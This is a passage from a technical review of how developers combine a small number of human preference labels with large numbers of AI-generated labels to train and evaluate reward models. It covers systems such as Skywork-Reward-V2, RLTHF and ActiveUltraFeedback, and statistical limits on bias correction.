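| RLAIF-V | Open model checks answers to 16,000 prompts | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% |
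| RLAIF-V | The model checks its own answers to 16,000 prompts | OmniLMM, 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | – | – | 13.6% | 45.9% |

All three methods cut errors about common objects by at least three-quarters. Human corrections required far less data, but the automatic methods reached lower final error rates. Finer comparisons are unreliable because the methods started from different models.

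OmniLMM's result is perhaps the most surprising, since the model improved by checking its own claims. Answering a yes-or-no question about a clock is easier than describing a whole room, so a model can catch errors in its own longer answers, except those it repeats when asked directly.

These scores also overstate how trustworthy the models became. On MHumanEval, more than a third of the answers still contained a mistake even in the best case. GPT-4V's error rates are partly due to its longer descriptions, which mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V's. In a comparison that also counted helpfulness, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained OmniLMM's answers to GPT-4V's only 28% of the time.

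### Human feedback on images and video since 2025

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the newer human datasets covered here, and its annotations address more than false statements. More than 50 annotators spent two months judging answers to about 30,000 questions, including 4,235 about videos. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and explained their rankings. This produced over 120,000 preference pairs. Questions that called for a long answer about an image took annotators more than eight minutes each on average.

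Annotators also turned ties into usable comparisons. If every answer was poor, they wrote a correct one. If several were equally good, they inserted an error into one, much as OpenAI's contractors had inserted bugs into code.

The team also trained a generative reward model. The annotators' explanations were accurate but so short that training on them directly did not significantly improve the model. The team therefore had GPT-4o expand them and told it not to add new claims. The resulting 7-billion-parameter reward model beat several models ten times its size on reward-model benchmarks. As with ImageDoctor, people identified the errors and a stronger model supplied the fuller wording.

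Zhang and colleagues argue that human annotators were necessary because even GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing answers about images. That was a fair reason in early 2025, but GPT-4o is now old, and a developer should test a current model before paying for eight minutes of annotation per question. Human data of this kind also remained scarce. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) says that preference data combining images and text is much harder and more expensive to collect than text data, and that good public reward models for images and text are extremely rare.

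In these experiments, MM-RLHF's reward model gave more weight to the human-labelled pairs that it scored furthest apart in quality. It did not label new data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators and the reward model could share the labelling in future, which would require a way to decide which comparisons still need a person.

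## Directing scarce human labels to the comparisons AI gets wrong

A good LLM judge already labels most ordinary pairs correctly, so a developer who sends random pairs to people pays mostly for labels the judge would have got right. Sending only the pairs the judge gets wrong would be better, but nobody knows which those are without checking. Two systems from 2025 use a reward model to guess which ones they are. Skywork-Reward-V2 selects pairs that resemble the reward model's past failures, and RLTHF selects pairs whose AI labels disagree with the reward model.

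### From human-checked pairs to a million AI labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released in July 2025, Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable. Skywork AI wanted to find the good labels without having people read every pair.

Before people judge a pair, language models write a note on it. The note gives the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the Titanic question, the guideline for annotators might be to check the number of survivors before considering style.

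The annotators correct the note and choose the better answer. They must use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They may also consult the strongest available models, but they must make the final judgement themselves. They discard pairs they can't rank, such as two answers that ask the user for the same clarification in different words.

The researchers then repeat a loop eight times:

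1. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the researchers test it on the human-checked pairs.
2. For each human-checked pair, the system retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieves more of them if the reward model did badly on the human-checked pair.
3. Several language models label each retrieved pair. Their prompt includes up to eight similar human-checked pairs, with the notes and the human choices. Each model votes several times, and the system combines the votes.
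4. The new AI labels join the reward model's training data, and the newly human-checked pairs join the test set.

The number of pairs retrieved in the second step, k, depends on p, the probability the reward model gives to the answer people chose:

- if p is 0.5 or less, k = 8
- if p is above 0.5, k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

Suppose people chose the Titanic answer with the right number of survivors, but the reward model gives it a probability of only 0.3. The system then retrieves eight similar pairs. If the probability were 0.7, it would retrieve three (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up), and if it were 0.95, only one.

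The loop therefore uses human labels first to decide what the language models should label next, and then as examples in the prompt. It accumulated about a million pairs in total.

The researchers say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the true number is probably much lower. They also report that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At their estimated cost per pair, that many labels would cost $8,000 to $84,000. Some of the authors also labelled pairs without pay, so another developer might have to pay more.

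### Filtering the rest without people

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs, which already have preference labels. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a separate one trained only on human-checked pairs.

- If both reward models prefer A, the pair stays.
- If the human-trained model prefers A but the other prefers B, LLM judges decide, again with human-checked examples in their prompt.
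- If the human-trained model prefers B, the pair goes.

This left 26 million pairs. When the researchers also added back discarded pairs with their labels swapped, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

To test the filter, people judged a random sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it swapped. When two of Skywork's older reward models did the filtering, the figures were only 71% and 60%. The human-trained model alone reached 84% and 88%, so it accounts for most of the filter's quality. This is good evidence that the common recipe could work, at least for simple labels, with a model trained on perhaps 100,000 careful human choices correcting the labels on millions of other pairs.

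The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 on the same benchmarks. A panel of all Skywork's LLM judges, voting together, averaged 86.0, so the 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched it at a small fraction of the cost per label. The panel was better at recognising correct answers, and the small model was slightly better at predicting people's preferences.

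### How much people contributed

In an early version of the project, training on 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model.

The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, using only the first of the eight rounds because rerunning all eight would have taken too long. The table shows how the reward model's average score changed.

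| Experiment | Version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Who curates new pairs | LLM judges alone | 0.1 |
| | People | 2.3 |
| | LLM judges with similar human-labelled examples, compared with plain LLM labelling | 0.9 |
| What annotators can use | Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| | The written notes as well | 1.1 |
| | The full protocol, with search and language models | 3.2 |

Unaided annotators helped surprisingly little. Their gain of 0.4 points may not be real, because each version in the second experiment used a different set of pairs, and models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit appeared only when annotators had guidelines, search and strong language models.

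So "human curation" here means people working with AI, and the experiment can't separate their contributions because it didn't test a language model with the same notes and tools but no person. The judges in the first round were mostly ordinary chat models, and the team didn't add models with web search until near the end.

A second test measured how often different methods reproduced the labels in the human-checked set.

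| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The annotators who produced the reference labels used language models, which favours methods that combine humans and language models. Even so, the examples raised agreement on subjective pairs by seven points, which suggests that a judge can learn some of the annotators' standards from a few relevant cases.

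The first-round result of 0.1 points probably understates what language models can do alone. In an eight-round test, filtering with language models and a reward model, but no human-labelled examples, raised the score from 71.0 to 74.2. The human-guided version reached 79.0, or 83.0 with swapped labels added. The version without human examples filtered pairs that the human-guided loop had collected, so it still benefited indirectly from human input.

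None of these experiments tests whether looking for the reward model's errors was worthwhile. The first-round comparisons all used a random sample of new pairs, so they measure the value of better labels, not better selection. Skywork's annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, where a right answer is easiest to establish, and the researchers acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

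### How RLTHF finds suspicious labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared targeted with random selection of pairs for human labeling. In this Microsoft method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model then trains on these labels.

For each pair, the researchers subtract the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose. A large positive gap means the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and a negative gap means it gives the rejected answer a higher reward. The reward model can disagree with a label it was trained on because it learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o usually favours accurate summaries but chooses an inaccurate one in a single pair, the other pairs can outweigh that label.

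The researchers sort the pairs by gap, from highest to lowest. Ten pairs might look like this:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −3.5 |

The gap falls steeply at first, levels off, and then falls steeply again. Three points divide the list:

- The **elbow** is where the first steep fall ends, here at pair 3. GPT-4o's labels up to this point are probably right, so the method accepts them.
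- The **knee** is where the second steep fall begins, here at pair 7. Labels beyond it are much less reliable.
- The **reflection point** is where the gap equals that of the elbow with the sign reversed, here −2.0, between pairs 9 and 10. Beyond it, the reward model disagrees so strongly that the method swaps the label without asking anyone.

People start at the reflection point, so they would look at pair 9 first, then pair 8. The next reward model trains on the corrected pairs, the accepted pairs, and some of the pairs between the elbow and the knee. A "back-off ratio" sets how far from the knee this selection stops. A higher ratio removes more wrong labels but leaves less varied data. Training also repeats each human-labelled pair four times to give it more influence.

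The new reward model sorts the pairs again, and people correct another batch. Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter per round, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

### Targeted and random labels compared

RLTHF used two datasets that already had human labels: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 161,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. It used 6% of the human labels for HH-RLHF (about 9,700) and 7% for TL;DR (about 6,500). Accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR, which RLTHF describes as comparable to full human labelling.

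They then used each set of labels to train a language model with DPO. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answers after DPO to its answers before.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF clearly beat random selection with the same number of human labels. Its lead over full human labelling is less certain, because a two-point difference on about 4,000 test prompts is close to what chance could produce.

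Starting with a weaker labeller made little difference. With GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, RLTHF reached 62.4% on TL;DR.

Finding the right pairs improved accuracy little on its own. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels but no back-off (leaving out doubtful AI labels) or repetition, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. Removing only the repetition reduced accuracy much less, so back-off was probably the more important step.

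### What it means to match human labels

Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels for these pairs from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. In every experiment, they supplied the resulting labels whenever RLTHF selected a pair for human labeling.

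Cleaning the labels changes what the main result means, but there was a good reason to do it. Both datasets contain many mistakes, and language models trained on the cleaned labels had higher win rates than those trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% against 59.4% on TL;DR).

The original annotators agreed with the cleaned labels about 75% of the time on HH-RLHF and 80% on TL;DR, while GPT-4o's initial labels agreed 74.7% and 78.8% of the time. In the experiment, every human correction was right by definition. If RLTHF had instead sent its suspicious pairs to the original annotators, their labels might have been hardly better than GPT-4o's. They might even have been less accurate than the annotators' average, because the suspicious pairs include the hardest ones.

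The result shows that 6–7% of a very consistent set of labels was enough to recover most of the rest, but it doesn't show that the same share of ordinary annotators' labels can replace the full set. The RLTHF paper notes that human errors get mixed up with the hard pairs the method selects and can spread through later rounds.

A developer could pay for more reliable corrections. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. Having three annotators label 6% of the pairs would take three times the advertised effort, as much as labelling 18% once. That is still a large saving, but about one in six labels would be wrong. A stricter protocol like Skywork's may be a better use of the money.

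RLTHF also misses errors caused by a bias the reward model has learned from GPT-4o, such as a preference for long answers. The affected pairs end up before the elbow, where the method accepts them without review, except for a sample of fewer than 0.1% of the pairs in this region that people check. That sample would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects a few percent of pairs.

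### Sending uncertain cases to real people

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues shows how well people do on cases that are difficult for an AI. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People decided instead of the model on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

On those 280 sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters 71.3%. Using human labels for only those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though humans were only 80.6% accurate across the full set, below the model. The majority of a later group of raters, who could see search results and selected quotations, was right on 84.5% of the same sentences.

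The raters improved on the model, but they were far from perfect, unlike the correctors in the RLTHF experiment. Each sentence needed five or six ratings on average. Routing helped only because the model's accuracy fell much more than people's on the difficult sentences.

A confidence threshold reflects only whether the AI is unsure, not whether people would do better. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) addresses this by learning which preference pairs to route to people and which to AI. A learned router could, in principle, avoid sending people the kinds of pairs they tend to find just as confusing as the AI does.

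The more accurate labeller can also be another model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model judges the cases where its uncertainty is low, and the rest go to DeepSeek-R1, a judge that is much more expensive to run. Choosing cases by uncertainty worked better than sending random ones to DeepSeek-R1, and the paper suggests sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators.

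However, not every measure of uncertainty is useful. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and the top two answers tied on 99% of a sample of 500 prompts. Checking the prompts with the smallest score gap between the top two answers worked no better than checking prompts at random.

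Ties were only part of the problem. The value of checking a prompt is

chance that the judge is wrong × how much worse its choice is when it is wrong

Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong answer on one prompt, where the two best answers differ in quality by 0.02. Checking its choice improves quality by 0.008 on average. On a second prompt, the judge has a 10% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would lose 0.2, so checking improves quality by 0.02 on average, more than twice as much. Selecting prompts with a small gap between scores may lead to checking the first prompt when the second would benefit more.

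Landesberg got better results by asking GPT-5 for a range around each score and checking the prompts with the widest ranges. Checking a quarter of the prompts this way achieved 26% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, compared with 5% when choosing prompts by the gap between scores. Scoring each answer five times and measuring the spread worked about as well. The checks used stored reference scores, so the study tests the selection method and not human annotators.

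RLTHF avoids the ties because its reward model gives continuous scores. But it also ranks pairs by how likely their labels are to be wrong, without accounting for how much each error matters.

### Choosing which answers to compare

RLTHF selects which labels to check in a fixed set of pairs, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects which answers to compare in the first place. For each prompt, 30 language models each write an answer. A reward model made of many small predictors estimates each answer's quality, and the disagreement among the predictors indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

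An obvious approach is to pick the comparison whose outcome is least certain. Suppose the estimates for three answers are:

- answer A: 2.0, give or take 0.5
- answer B: −1.0, give or take 1.0
- answer C: 1.8, give or take 0.6.

This approach would compare A with C, because A's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 29% to 79%. The researchers' DeltaUCB instead picks the pair with the largest possible difference within the estimated ranges. A could score as high as 2.5 and B as low as −2.0, a gap of 4.5, so it would compare A with B. Their other method, DRTS, draws a random value from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest value, then draws again and pairs it with the answer with the lowest.

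An LLM judge then scores the chosen answers for the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and the answer with the higher average is preferred. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. The table shows its gain in percentage points as a language model on four benchmarks and as a reward model on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
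|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same strong and weak model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training a language model on the most uncertain comparisons worked worse than training it on random ones. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, but performance on the other three benchmarks also improved. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match training on the full set chosen without these methods.

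These results are compatible with RLTHF's large gains from concentrating on doubtful pairs, because the two methods are used in different situations. RLTHF starts with an existing set of labels, where wrong ones do harm and are worth finding and fixing. When a developer can choose any comparison, two nearly equal answers are a poor choice because the model learns little from even a correct label.

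The pairs in the last row of the table needed no judge, because the researchers assumed that the larger of two Qwen models had written the better answer. Training a language model on these pairs with DPO worked slightly better than training it on the labelled ones. Human labels may therefore be unnecessary for DPO if a developer can generate answers with such obvious differences in quality. But the same pairs were much worse for training a reward model, which has to judge many kinds of answer, and they also did poorly with two alternatives to DPO.

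The savings apply only to labelling. Thirty models have to answer every prompt, and for these experiments the researchers had also scored all the answers in advance. They suggest choosing which models to use before generating any answers, but they haven't tested this.

The study also casts doubt on using benchmarks to choose a labeller. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the LLM judges Melikidze and colleagues tested, but in their early experiments, language models trained on pairs labelled with its rewards became significantly worse. When Skywork's researchers used the reward model directly in reinforcement learning, however, it produced better language models than their older reward models did. How well a reward model works may therefore depend on whether it labels pairs or gives rewards during training.

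### Bare choices and detailed feedback

Most of these systems collect or use little fine-grained feedback.

| System | Who judges the selected cases | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | People and LLM judges | A choice; people also correct the written note |
| Xu and colleagues | People, simulated with existing labels | A bare choice |
| Hybrid Preferences | People or AI | A bare choice |
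| Jain and colleagues | People | A verdict on one sentence |
| Melikidze and colleagues | An LLM judge | Four scores for each answer |

Skywork's corrected notes are the closest here to a human critique, but they describe what a good answer needs rather than where a particular answer fails. They also influence the reward model only through the LLM judges' prompts, because the reward model trains on choices alone. Similarly, ActiveUltraFeedback reduces its four scores to a single winner before training.

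None of these systems selects the answers that most need a written human critique. Critiques cost far more than choices between answers, so careful selection could save more. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's selection of convincing wrong solutions for step labelling, which relied on knowing the correct final answers.

Reward gaps would be an incomplete guide for this purpose. They can reveal pairs where the verdict is probably wrong, but judges often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. On such a pair, the reward model may agree with the judge, so RLTHF would accept the label and nobody would check the reasoning. To find these cases, a developer would have to test the critiques, for example by checking whether several critiques of the same pair identify the same faults.

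## Few fine-grained labels or many automated ones

The table lists what people contributed to each main system, how much data a feedback model then handled, and what the human feedback added. The last column uses the closest comparison each team made, so the baselines differ and the gains can't be ranked.

| System | Human budget | Form of feedback | What the feedback model then covered | Gain from the feedback |
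|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 75,000 solutions | Marks on steps | Up to 200 solutions to each problem | 72.9% of exam problems right, against 63.8% with final-answer labels |
| Wu and colleagues | About 2,800 answers | Marked errors | New answers during training | Preferred on 30.5% of questions, against 24.5% for training on choices |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 277 answers | Marked passages | Nothing | 169 Elo points over training on rankings |
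| CriticGPT | About 7,300 inserted bugs, plus ratings of critiques | Bug descriptions and ratings | Many ChatGPT answers rated "flawless" | Critiques preferred to prompted ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time |
| HelpSteer3 | 81,642 answers, 14,461 of them edited | Comments and edits | Answers to 22,644 prompts | 2.4 points on Arena Hard over self-criticism |
| RM-NLHF | 36,255 pairs | Critiques | About 128,000 pairs | 1.9 points of accuracy over verdicts only |
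| EnGRICH | 12,000 pairs | Critiques | 48,000 pairs | About 3 points of accuracy over verdicts only |
| RichHF-18K | 16,000 images | Marks and scores | About 100,000 images | New images more plausible in 52% of comparisons, old ones in 17% |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 answers | Corrections | Nothing | Answers with errors down from 65.1% to 55.5% |
| RLTHF | About 9,700 pairs, simulated | Choices | 161,000 pairs | 58.1% win rate, against 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels |
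| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Roughly 100,000 pairs | Choices and corrected notes | Tens of millions of pairs | 4.8 points over filtering without human examples |

Developers have so far scaled up human critiques much less than simple choices between answers. EnGRICH and RM-NLHF each extended a critique to about four other pairs, and NVIDIA's feedback model improved answers to fewer prompts than the number of answers people commented on. RLTHF covered about 17 pairs for each human choice, and Skywork AI covered hundreds. Among detailed forms of feedback, only step labels in mathematics come close, covering up to 32 solutions for each one that people marked. So nobody has yet shown that a few thousand human critiques can support millions of automated ones.

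### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose people prefer answers that cite a source in 55% of pairs, and a developer wants to detect this from labels. Perfect labels would show 55%. If each label is wrong 25% of the time at random, the labels show

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%

The lead over 50% has halved, but the random scatter in the average has hardly changed because each label was already close to a coin flip. Scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half the size takes four times as many labels.

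In general, an error rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, and a label is therefore worth about

(1 − 2e)²

of a perfect one. A label that is 90% right is worth 0.64 and one that is 75% right is worth 0.25, so the better label equals about 2.6 of the worse ones. A label that is 60% right is worth only 0.04.

The rule applies to slight tendencies that show up across many pairs, which make up most of what a reward model has to learn. It undervalues perfect labels on questions with a nearly certain answer, since one perfect label can be enough to answer them.

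Detailed feedback might also help because models may judge specific qualities more accurately than overall preference. Wu and colleagues' reward models picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, but the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. If the errors were random, one automated completeness label would carry as much information about completeness as eight automated preference labels carry about preference. A developer still has to decide how much completeness matters.

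Price, however, strongly favors AI labels. If an AI label costs a hundredth as much as a perfect human one, AI labels are the better value whenever their error rate e satisfies (1 − 2e)² > 0.01, that is, whenever they are right more than 55% of the time. If the errors are random, which is the weak assumption in this calculation, hardly anyone should pay for human labels.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

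Suppose people choose the longer answer in exactly half of all pairs, while a judge that is biased towards length chooses it in 56%. The squared error of an average is, in expectation,

bias² + variance of one label / number of labels

With 100,000 AI labels, the random error is only about 0.16 percentage points, but the estimate is still off by six points. For this question, they are about as useful as 70 unbiased human labels, which also have a typical error of six points, and another million AI labels would add nothing. The small random error also makes the AI labels look far more trustworthy than they are.

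Detailed feedback can reduce some biases. If the preferred answer is both longer and more accurate, a label that records only the choice doesn't show which quality mattered, while a critique can identify the wrong figure in the other answer. For example, NVIDIA's principle-based reward model was less easily misled by polished presentation than one trained on choices. But feedback models have biases too. One that has learned to criticize answers for missing details, as NVIDIA's did about the Earth's orbit, will repeat that criticism on every answer it evaluates.

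### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If the aim is to estimate an average, a small human sample can remove the bias from a large set of AI labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method that makes no assumptions about how the AI works:

1. The judge labels a large pool, and the developer takes the average.
2. People label a small random sample from the same source, and the judge labels that sample too.
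3. The average difference between the judge's labels and the human ones estimates the judge's bias.
4. The developer subtracts this difference from the average in step 1.

Suppose the judge prefers a new model's answers in 58% of the pool. On the human-labelled sample, it prefers them in 56% of pairs and people prefer them in 50%. Subtracting this 6-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 58 − 6 = 52%.

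A feedback model's errors on a sample of human labels will look too small if it was trained on that sample. A developer with 5,000 human labels therefore can't use all of them both to train the model and to measure its errors.

How much do the AI labels add? Take 500 human labels and 100,000 AI labels on a balanced yes-or-no question, where the two agree 80% of the time and the judge errs equally often in each direction. A yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.25, so the variance of the human average is 0.25/500, or 0.0005. The difference between the two labels is zero on 80% of pairs and plus or minus one on the rest, so it has a variance of 0.2. The corrected estimate then has a variance of

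0.2/500 + 0.25/100,000 = 0.0004025

People alone would need about 620 labels (0.25/0.0004025) to do as well, so the 100,000 AI labels have added only as much as about 120 human ones would.

Giving the AI labels less weight can make the corrected estimate more precise. *PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter, λ, that sets this weight, from zero (human labels alone) to one (the full correction above). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 780 human labels. The 95% margin of error falls from 4.4 percentage points with human labels alone to 3.9 with the full correction and 3.5 with the best λ.

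The result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. With the same numbers of labels:

| Judge agrees with people | Worth in human labels, simple correction | Worth in human labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 415 | 595 |
| 80% | 621 | 779 |
| 90% | 1,235 | 1,377 |
| 95% | 2,439 | 2,577 |

At 70% agreement, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge. More AI labels would hardly help in any row, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the 500 pairs used to measure the bias. At 80% agreement, an unlimited number of AI labels would raise the figure only from 779 to 781.

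### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on what any correction of this kind can achieve. In its setup, a developer wants to know how often a model's answers are good. Each answer has an expensive true score and a cheap score from a judge, both either 0 or 1.

Their first result is that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the true scores by more than

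1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The weighted correction is the best such method. For the balanced question above, ρ² equals (1 − 2e)², the value of a noisy label. With 80% agreement, that is 0.36 and the limit is 1.56.

The main theorem states that if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge's scores, however many there are, can therefore at most double the value of the true ones. The proof assumes that the developer picks the answers for human scoring at random and that the method uses only the scores, not the content of the answers.

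The actual saving can be well below a factor of two. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's scores are right 85% of the time. Even if all the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers, the saving is only a factor of 1.5. A judge can also be useless despite agreeing often with the true scores. If it approved a random 90% of this model's answers, it would get the average exactly right and agree with the true scores 82% of the time, but its scores would contain no information about which answers are right.

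In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, yes-or-no judge scores reached a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. These judges are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so progress in both doesn't remove the limit.

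A judge can exceed the limit if judging is easier than answering. If it makes at most half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from two to four. Specialised feedback models could meet this condition, and Dorner and colleagues mention trained evaluators as one way around their result. Better ways of choosing which answers people score might also help, although dividing the answers into groups and sampling from each rarely exceeded a factor of two in their tests.

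The theorem applies to estimating averages, not to training reward models. A reward model only needs to rank answers usefully, which doesn't require an unbiased estimate, and human labels can improve the labeller itself as well as correct its average. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a feedback model that makes each human label ten times as useful in training. It does limit how far a developer can reduce the number of human labels needed to measure whether the training worked.

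### A weak labeller trained on part of the data

In Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, the feedback model is tiny, with 125 million parameters. The experiment used 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF:

1. The small model trains with DPO on the pairs whose human labels it may see.
2. It labels the remaining pairs, choosing the answer with the higher DPO reward.
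3. A larger model trains on those labels.
4. A copy of the larger model trains on the same remaining pairs with their original human labels.

A separate reward model then scored both copies' answers. The table shows the results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

| Human labels used to train the labeller | Score with the labeller's labels | Score with human labels |
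|---|---|---|
| About 6,250 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 12,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 25,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

The automated labels did about as well as human ones at every budget. Differences of 0.2, like the lead in the last row, don't mean much, because the copy trained on human labels got its lowest score in the first row, where it had the most pairs to learn from (about 94,000). When GPT-4 compared the two copies' answers, it preferred each about equally often. The two kinds of label also performed similarly with larger models, with models from other families, and on summaries of Reddit posts.

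At the largest budget, half the dataset had human labels, which isn't a small share. The row with 6,250 is more relevant to a developer with scarce feedback, and both copies did worse there than in the other rows.

Labels from prompted GPT-4 gave a score of 4.52, slightly below the small model's 4.84. A small model trained on labels from a dataset's annotators can therefore rival a much stronger judge that wasn't. Training a larger labeller made little difference.

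The small model agreed with the human labels surprisingly rarely, only 60.6% of the time. Tao and Li tested whether its errors behaved like random ones by flipping human labels at random until agreement was also 60.6%. Training on the resulting labels gave a score of only 3.91. The small model's errors were systematic and occurred mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. The scoring reward model agreed with the small model in 44% of its disagreements with the human labels.

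### Five hundred labels stretched to 50,000

Tao and Li's comparison doesn't show whether using a labeller is better than training the larger model directly on the existing human labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared these two approaches using only 500 labels.

Their labeller is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It learns from the 500 pairs to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, then labels up to 50,000 more pairs. Training the probe takes less than a minute.

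On HH-RLHF, an LLM judge compared models trained on the probe's labels with the same models trained with DPO on the 500 human labels. The judge preferred the probe version for four of the five models, though one of those four results was practically a tie. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the probe version won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. The smallest model did slightly worse with the probe's labels.

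The researchers then gave the direct method more human labels while the probe kept its 500. Direct training overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, so the probe made its 500 labels as useful as perhaps two to five times as many. That gain is useful but much smaller than the hundredfold increase in the number of labels. DPO is also particularly sensitive to wrong labels. With IPO, a related training method, models trained on the probe's labels often matched or beat models trained on all 50,000 human labels, though one or both of the models compared sometimes produced degenerate text.

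The probe agreed with the human labels 57–62% of the time, about the same as Tao and Li's small model. If the human labels were perfect and the errors random, 50,000 labels at 60% agreement would be as useful as 2,000 human labels. This estimate fits the probe's results quite well but is far too low for Tao and Li's model, whose 50,000 labels did as well as 50,000 human ones.

Noise in the human labels can explain the second result. HH-RLHF's annotators agreed with each other only about 63% of the time, which implies that each was right about 75% of the time if their errors were independent. A labeller that matches such an annotator 60.6% of the time is right about 71% of the time, and each of its labels is worth about two-thirds of a human label. But the same correction would make the probe's labels together worth nearly 30,000 human labels, and they clearly weren't worth that many with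 DPO.

No single value fits both experiments. They used different models, training settings and judges, but the most likely explanation is that the labellers made different kinds of errors. A probe with only 500 examples may rely on crude cues, while Tao and Li's labeller went wrong mainly on close comparisons. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how useful automated labels are for training, and a developer has to train on them to find out.

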